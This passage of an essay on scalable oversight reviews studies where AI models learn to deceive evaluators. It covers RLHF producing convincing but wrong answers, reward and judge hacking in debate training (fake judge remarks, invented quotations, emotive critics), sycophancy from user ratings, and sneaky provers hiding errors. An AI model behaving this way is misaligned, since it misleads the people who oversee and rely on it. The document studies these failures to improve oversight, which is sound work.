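When a judge in one of these experiments believes the wrong debater, the judge loses a few points and the debater does not change. In RLHF, the overseer's judgments train the model, so his mistakes affect its later answers. Goldman's novice avoids this problem because the experts he has to choose between were trained without his input.

### Correctness, approval and reward

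Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that a developer would like to be the same:

- correctness, which experts with unlimited time could establish, or a full set of tests in the case of a computer program
- human approval, the verdict of an ordinary evaluator with a few minutes to spare
- the training reward, a score from a reward model or another automatic stand-in for the evaluator

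Training directly raises a model's reward, but it makes the model's answers more correct only as long as correct answers are the easiest way to get a higher reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up because the model has learned to exploit errors in the scoring.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are obviously wrong and 10% are subtly wrong. The judge approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the obviously wrong ones. He also approves 99% of the subtly wrong ones, perhaps because they leave out the awkward qualifications that a right answer needs. After each round of training, the share of each kind of answer becomes

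old share × approval rate for that kind / overall approval rate.

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge approves | Wrong answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% | 32% |
| 1 | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| 2 | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| 20 | 47% | 95% | 99% |

Training helps at first because it removes the obvious mistakes. But subtly wrong answers become slightly more common relative to right ones with each round, and eventually outnumber them. The judge's standards stay the same, and if he looked only at his approval rate, he would think the model was still improving.

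The last column also shows why a rising false positive rate is hard to interpret by itself. After one round the model is much better, yet the judge accepts a much larger share of its remaining errors because the ones he could spot are gone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that do safety research. Optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is worrying when approval rises but correctness doesn't.

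### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for that case in two tasks. In one, a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered two-option questions about QuALITY stories and gave an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

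They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. The "task-specific" one was trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about QuALITY stories for Khan and colleagues. The "general" one was trained on the choices of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

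The researchers then had people evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the stories, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the story and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

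| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Tossing a coin would have given an error rate of 50%, so with the task-specific reward, people who had access to the story did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question.

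Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The evaluators also kept trying. Those judging stories used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed the kind of mistake the models made. Before training, the question-answering model might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about scientific publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on testing. In one case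 the later program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the evaluator thought of, while the earlier program often failed the first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. They concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it, even when nobody intends any deception.

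### What a re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on this work. When they reran the training for the general reward, they reproduced the published result, but their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published pre-RLHF model similarly chose B for 88.5% of the questions. This made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

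They found that the program cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the stories average about 5,000. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. For about 86–88% of the questions it did not, so the model being trained could only guess and then had to defend its guess.

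The reward models were in an even worse position because they were given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. If a model cannot find the right answer and its reward model cannot recognise it, training can only teach the model to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up. They gave both models the whole story, which required a newer version of Llama that could take in longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. This time, the reward and accuracy rose together.

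A further test used the newer model and the reasoning but again cut the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the slight decline in the original experiment must also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would have been somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programming task.

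Their own evidence is limited. They fixed only one of the three set-ups, the general reward, and did not repeat the human evaluations. They did not rerun the task-specific reward, which produced the rise in false positives from 41.0% to 65.1%, even though its reward model had not seen the stories either. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and they had little computing time.

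In reply, Wen and colleagues defended both features as realistic. They argued that human evaluators often lack the time to read a long document, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had not read the stories. They also said that training software commonly cuts off long texts. The leading AI companies can probably afford to avoid this, they added, but many others can't. The comparison with Khan and colleagues is weak, because their judges had an opponent's arguments and software that verified quotations, while this reward model had neither. The point about time is better, but it applies only to the reward model, since a developer has no reason to ask the model in training about a text it hasn't seen.

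The critique therefore undermines the claim that this is what ordinary RLHF does. With the stories restored, answering correctly was the easiest way to earn a higher reward, and the model learned to do so. The critique does not undermine the results from the evaluators, who read a real model's answers with the story in front of them and accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. Training with a reward model without access to the story was enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model how to fool them.

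The faulty set-up also resembles a common situation in practice. The patient who asks about a painkiller may not mention that her kidneys are weak, and then neither the chatbot nor a rater who sees only the conversation can know the right answer. If raters prefer a confident answer over a reply that asks about her kidneys, training will favour the confident answer.

### When lay users do the rating

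So far the overseer has been someone a company pays to rate answers, but users rate answers too. Like the patient, anyone who compares two replies on Chatbot Arena is choosing between sources she may be unable to check. Her choice can help train a reward model, as such choices did in this experiment. Wen and colleagues point out that these ratings often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend about a minute on them. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a lay user who presses one is acting as an overseer, even if she doesn't know it.

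The patient's ratings differ from a paid rater's in ways that matter for training. The paid rater has instructions and perhaps a reference work, and doesn't care what the answer is, while the patient would like to hear that her painkiller is safe. If the chatbot tells her so, she may give it a thumbs-up at once. Any damage to her kidneys will show up long after the rating, and nobody will connect it to the chatbot's answer.

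Training on ratings like hers rewards sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. The company later said that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

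Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction between users' feedback and paid raters' judgments. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they write that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in commercial products, but they question how far it happens with paid raters. On this evidence, the lay user is a more dangerous overseer than the paid rater, and she also bears the consequences of the model's answers.

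### Training through debate

A model trained on a lone judge's approval may learn to exploit his errors, but an opponent who points out those errors might prevent this. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, although most later experiments have used it only to help judges. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and the researchers assigned the sides. In 2026, several groups instead trained models that choose their own answers.

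Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of the training and used only for measurement. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the solver could at first, but the solver soon overtook it. In the debate version, a critic, which was the same model as the solver in a different role, attacked each solution before the judge voted. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r.

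Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as in the made-up example. The solver had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or the critic into its solutions. A third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, this trick did not develop, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that trained on the answer key, so debate closed

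(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop.

In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which was biased towards length, ruled for it on almost every problem. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors at length. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such measure, the default result of debate training is probably judge hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's errors and biases instead of giving correct answers.

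Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it got no reward for conceding. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and the judge often believed it.

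Wells and colleagues (2026) saw more of this in *Research update*. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, but used a much weaker judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the judge got worse because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it would first agree that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

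The solver improved even though the judge rejected most of its correct solutions, because training responds to differences in reward. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average. Judge hacking by the critic therefore does less harm if the developer wants only the solver's answers. It would do a great deal of harm to anyone who relied on the verdicts or read the critic's objections to decide what to believe.

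Wells and colleagues blame two features of their debates. The critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic for objections the solver can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. These features can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had the same incentive and also spoke last, yet the judge remained reliable. The word limit and stronger judge in that experiment probably helped. Wells and colleagues also found that judge hacking developed more slowly with a stronger judge. Their published curves come from a single training run for each procedure, and they caution against overinterpreting the gain in accuracy.

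To avoid the expense of training, a third group had models write many drafts and kept those that did best with the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that where this selection led to judge hacking, more rounds of debate reduced it. Improving the critic along with the solver worked barely better than keeping the critic fixed. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Choosing among drafts is a weaker form of optimization than training, so a fixed critic may be enough for selection but unable to keep up with a solver that is being trained.

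Trial lawyers would recognize the critics' tricks of length, emphasis and false quotation, but all the judges in these studies were AI models, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check.

### Exploiting human judges, and juries as a defence

There is some evidence of what such training would teach a model to do. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The rewritten side might add another supporting reason and speak at greater length, keep returning to a fact from its opening, use technical jargon, or commit one of seven logical fallacies. This side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

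Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story. Their verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself, so the study can't show which of them worked. The longer speeches also contained an extra argument, so they didn't test length alone.

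Liu and colleagues had also discarded any rewritten debate that failed to sway at least one of six AI judges. The 8.6-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much rhetoric matters in general, but a more realistic one for RLHF, which also selects for whatever works on an automatic judge and then shows the result to people. Only one side used the techniques, whereas two debaters with the same training would both use them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

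Random errors by judges add noise to training, but a model can learn to exploit an error that judges make consistently. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes such errors as a weak point for debate. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision, and notes that there is little research on them in this setting.

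Voudouris also wrote a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata about judge hacking in recursive debates, which repeatedly narrow the dispute, as OpenAI's physics debates did. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, consistent errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

A rough calculation shows why narrowing the dispute makes small errors dangerous. Suppose a judge is wrong about one simple claim in twenty, and an honest argument consists of 30 such claims. If the errors fall at random, the chance that the argument contains at least one claim he gets wrong is

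1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79.

Even if a judge is right about 95% of claims on average, a dishonest debater who knows him well can steer the dispute to a claim he gets wrong. If three judges make unrelated errors, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and the chance that the argument contains at least one claim the majority would get wrong falls from 79% to about 20%. If all the judges share the same misconceptions, the chance stays at 79%, however many judges there are.

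Carro and colleagues found that taking a vote of three judges improved accuracy a little, but their experiment doesn't test this defence properly. Their debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, so they could not search for claims that a jury would get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata think the crucial measure is how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could reach.

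## Critiques and explanations written for human checkers

Many overseers review one answer at a time, with no second AI to argue against it. A developer can still give them an assistant model that points out possible mistakes, looks up evidence or explains its own verdict. The overseer then has to decide whether to believe the assistant, which may be no easier than judging the answer.

Critiques are written in the hope that confirming a mistake takes less skill than finding one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Leike gives the example of a bug in a large program. A programmer may never spot it, but she can check it herself if someone names the line responsible and an input that triggers it. To measure whether such help works, Leike recommends that researchers plant a flaw in an ordinary answer, have some people review it with help and others without, and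 compare how many in each group find it. This works even for tasks with no answer key, because the researchers know what they changed.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used this method with summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some also saw eight model-written critiques and could copy any of them into their list with a click.

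Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other listed flaws were real, and accepted 71% of those listed with help and 73% of those listed without it. Reviewers with help were therefore not much less careful, but their longer lists contained more spurious flaws as well as more real ones. Real flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that spurious ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

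Overseers in RLHF often have to pick the better of two answers, and a longer list of flaws may not help them choose. Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on that task. Critiques written by people significantly improved the choices, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. They dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling.

An assistant can also fail to put what it knows into words. Saunders and colleagues compared choosing between summaries using the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed with choosing based on a person's judgement of how serious the flaws named by the model were. The model's estimate led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. Apparently, the models could recognise some bad summaries but could not tell a reviewer what was wrong with them.

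### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, described them, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used those ratings to train the critic by RLHF. A contractor who had planted a bug knew whether a critique had found it, which made it harder for the critic to earn a high rating just by sounding right.

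The human reviewers in this study were not laypeople. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught more of the planted bugs than they did. On mistakes ChatGPT made naturally, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that covered more points caught more real bugs and also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 drafts and choosing the one with the highest value of

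reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A higher λ gives a more thorough critic that raises more false alarms. They do not know which setting would make overseers most accurate.

Some contractors began with CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer imaginary bugs, though still more than in critiques contractors wrote alone. Leike had hoped for much the same division of work, in which the model finds problems and a person removes the false alarms.

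McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked flawless answers down as heavily only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

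Nobody in this study trained a model on the assisted ratings to see whether the model improved. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. A model in training could learn to exploit these new biases, as the solvers and critics in the debate experiments did.

### Explanations and evidence

A critic leaves the verdict to the reviewer, but many assistants give a verdict and explain it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People worked faster with the explanations but relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a substitute for reading the passages, especially when the stakes are high.

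Sophie Bridgers and others at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an assistant's output cause this. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave before the results were ready, Bridgers explained why average accuracy isn't enough to judge an assistant. Help can raise the average while making people worse on the questions the assistant gets wrong, which is a sign of over-reliance. If people still make mistakes where the assistant is right, they are relying on it too little.

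In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them, less often than people working alone.

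Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the help did not lower their accuracy. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. These two effects cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve significantly overall.

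According to Jain and colleagues, Si's group and others had found that showing people explanations for and against a claim reduces over-reliance on the AI but makes them rely on it too little when it is right. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed raters two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The paired outputs did no harm when the assistant was wrong and gave no benefit when it was right. The researchers suspect that raters ignored them.

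The quotations improved a system that combined the AI with human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. When people took over the 280 doubtful ones, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also had the quotations. But in a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

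### Several candidate answers

Jain and colleagues studied only fact-checking. Two studies in 2026 covered a wider range of tasks and tested whether people catch more errors when they see alternatives to the AI's preferred answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

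*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks related to AI oversight, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. It tested two forms of AI help. The first listed up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and with the model's confidence hidden. The second split the task into subtasks and suggested answers to those where the model's confidence was high. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI's own answer was right and when it was wrong.

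| Study | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, with reasoning and a verdict | about +15 | Significantly lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Two answers with explanations | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three answers with reasons | +7.3 | −16.1 |
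| Shi and colleagues | Subtasks with suggested answers | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The average hides most of this. In the three-answer condition the AI was right on 65.3% of tasks and wrong on 34.7%, so the overall change was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points.

An overseer who looked only at that figure would see little effect from the help and miss that people corrected 36.7% of the AI's errors without it but only 20.6% with it. A perfect referee, who could always tell whether to believe the person or the AI, would reach 78.0% accuracy with unaided people but only about 72% with assisted people, because assisted people's mistakes overlap more with the AI's. The assisted overseer is therefore closer to the follower in Goldman's guru example, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word.

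People also used the alternatives poorly. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, those who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about values. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the changes. The results also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised scores by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while the candidate answers lowered them by 26 points on a factual test, where the assistant had no access to web search. Xu and colleagues found no loss when the AI was wrong, perhaps because they gave this help only on questions that people usually got wrong anyway. Neither study tested quotations alone, so neither contradicts the finding by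 Jain and colleagues that evidence can help without misleading, though that finding comes from a single task and the effect faded with practice.

### Answers trained to be checkable

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check, which makes a separate assistant less necessary. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be needed by training a model on school mathematics problems and rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

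Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round went as follows:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.
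3. They train the prover on a reward that depends on V′, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average of its batch. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one late example, Tom and Jerry have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution adds up the rooms correctly but then gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The correct figure is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. A hurried reader could easily miss the error, but anyone who redoes the division will find it.

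Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions from the helpful prover, again with 45 seconds for each and no calculator. Over successive rounds people became faster and more accurate, although only the small verifier had taken part in the training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model and were correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax, and suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem freely and another rewrite the solution for readers.

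The wrong solutions in these judgements were all ones the prover had written while trying to be right. In a pilot with ten people, accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, though practice or fatigue may have affected the result because the pilot showed the rounds in order over a month. The game therefore made honest mistakes easier to catch, but it also produced a model that may be better at hiding deliberate ones.

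The method also needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether a solution is correct. In a variant that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not significantly improve, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot. The game worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but failed with a much smaller verifier and with one as large as the prover.

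### Judging one step at a time

If a whole argument is too much for one person to check, several people can each check a part. Ought (2020), a research non-profit, tested this with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Judgements of the steps were more accurate than judgements of the bare claim, which were no better than chance, and participants exposed some false claims by identifying an implausible step. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that people varied widely in how they judged a step and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

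Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which every extra check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one. Suppose each check rejects a false claim half the time and a true one 3% of the time, independently of the other checks. With five checks, a false claim passes all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and a true one with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. With ten checks, the figures are about 0.1% and 74%.

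Recent studies show that the benefit of human help depends heavily on how a task is divided. Xu and colleagues had a model split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required web searches and by 25 on questions about long stories, though the study used only a handful of questions of each kind. Accuracy did not rise on three tests of deception. Xu and colleagues think this was because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. When Shi and colleagues tried a similar method on questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

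### Help that checks and help that persuades

Zhang and colleagues adopt a criterion that Fok and Weld proposed in 2024, which is that AI help improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. A likelihood ratio like the one for unrebutted arguments makes this more precise. The weight a reviewer should give to a piece of help is

P(it holds up | answer right) / P(it holds up | answer wrong),

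where "holds up" means that the help survives whatever test the reviewer can apply. A fluent explanation with nothing to test will usually hold up in either case, so the ratio is close to 1. A verified quotation or an input that crashes a program is harder to produce for the wrong side.

The paid rater described at the beginning could get either kind of help with the painkiller question. An assistant might explain that healthy kidneys compensate at normal doses, which she would find plausible whether or not it settled the matter. Or it might quote the leaflet's warning about the combination, which she can look up. The leaflet could be out of date or not apply to this dose, so the ratio is finite, but it is well above 1.

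A critique or explanation can help people check an AI's work if they are able to test its claims, but it may only persuade those who aren't. CriticGPT's contractors could run the code to find out whether a reported bug was real. Someone who can't program would have to trust the critique, and might believe the imaginary bugs as readily as the real ones.

People's impressions of an AI are a poor guide to whether it has informed or misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could move average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and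 afterwards trusted AI more. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Even so, a developer who chose the assistant that overseers rated more informative could well end up with the one that misled them.

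## Mathematicians and machine-checked proofs they have not read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. People would normally ask a number theorist whether such a proof was right, but Alpöge published only about 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was 60,000.

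Much like the patient, the number theorists had an answer from a source that had outperformed them, and they could not follow its reasons. Yet specialists declared the proof correct within a day.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, statements of theorems, and proofs. Each step of a proof has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program, the kernel, tests every step and rejects the proof if any fails. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the argument or find it plausible. For example, the kernel accepts "twelve is even" given "every multiple of four is even" and "twelve is a multiple of four", because one rule allows a general statement to be applied to a particular case.

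The proof checker's kernel applies the same test to every step, so an error is no more likely to go undetected in a long proof than in a short one. This removes the problem that obfuscated arguments caused in OpenAI's physics debates.

Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 years of one person's work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. New proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

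### Certifying the Riemann proof

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem. He published them eight days before Alpöge's release. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the people who maintain the language and its library, answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

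1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalised it, well before there was a proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some similar one? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
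4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? Several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it too. Two of these checkers are themselves formally verified, which means that they never accept a false proof as long as set theory is sound.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

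Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further assumptions. It does not prove any of these outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them.

### What the kernel cannot settle

The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement expresses the question they meant to ask. Buzzard illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

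People would notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the Lean version also required c to be smaller than a, the theorem would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's theorem.

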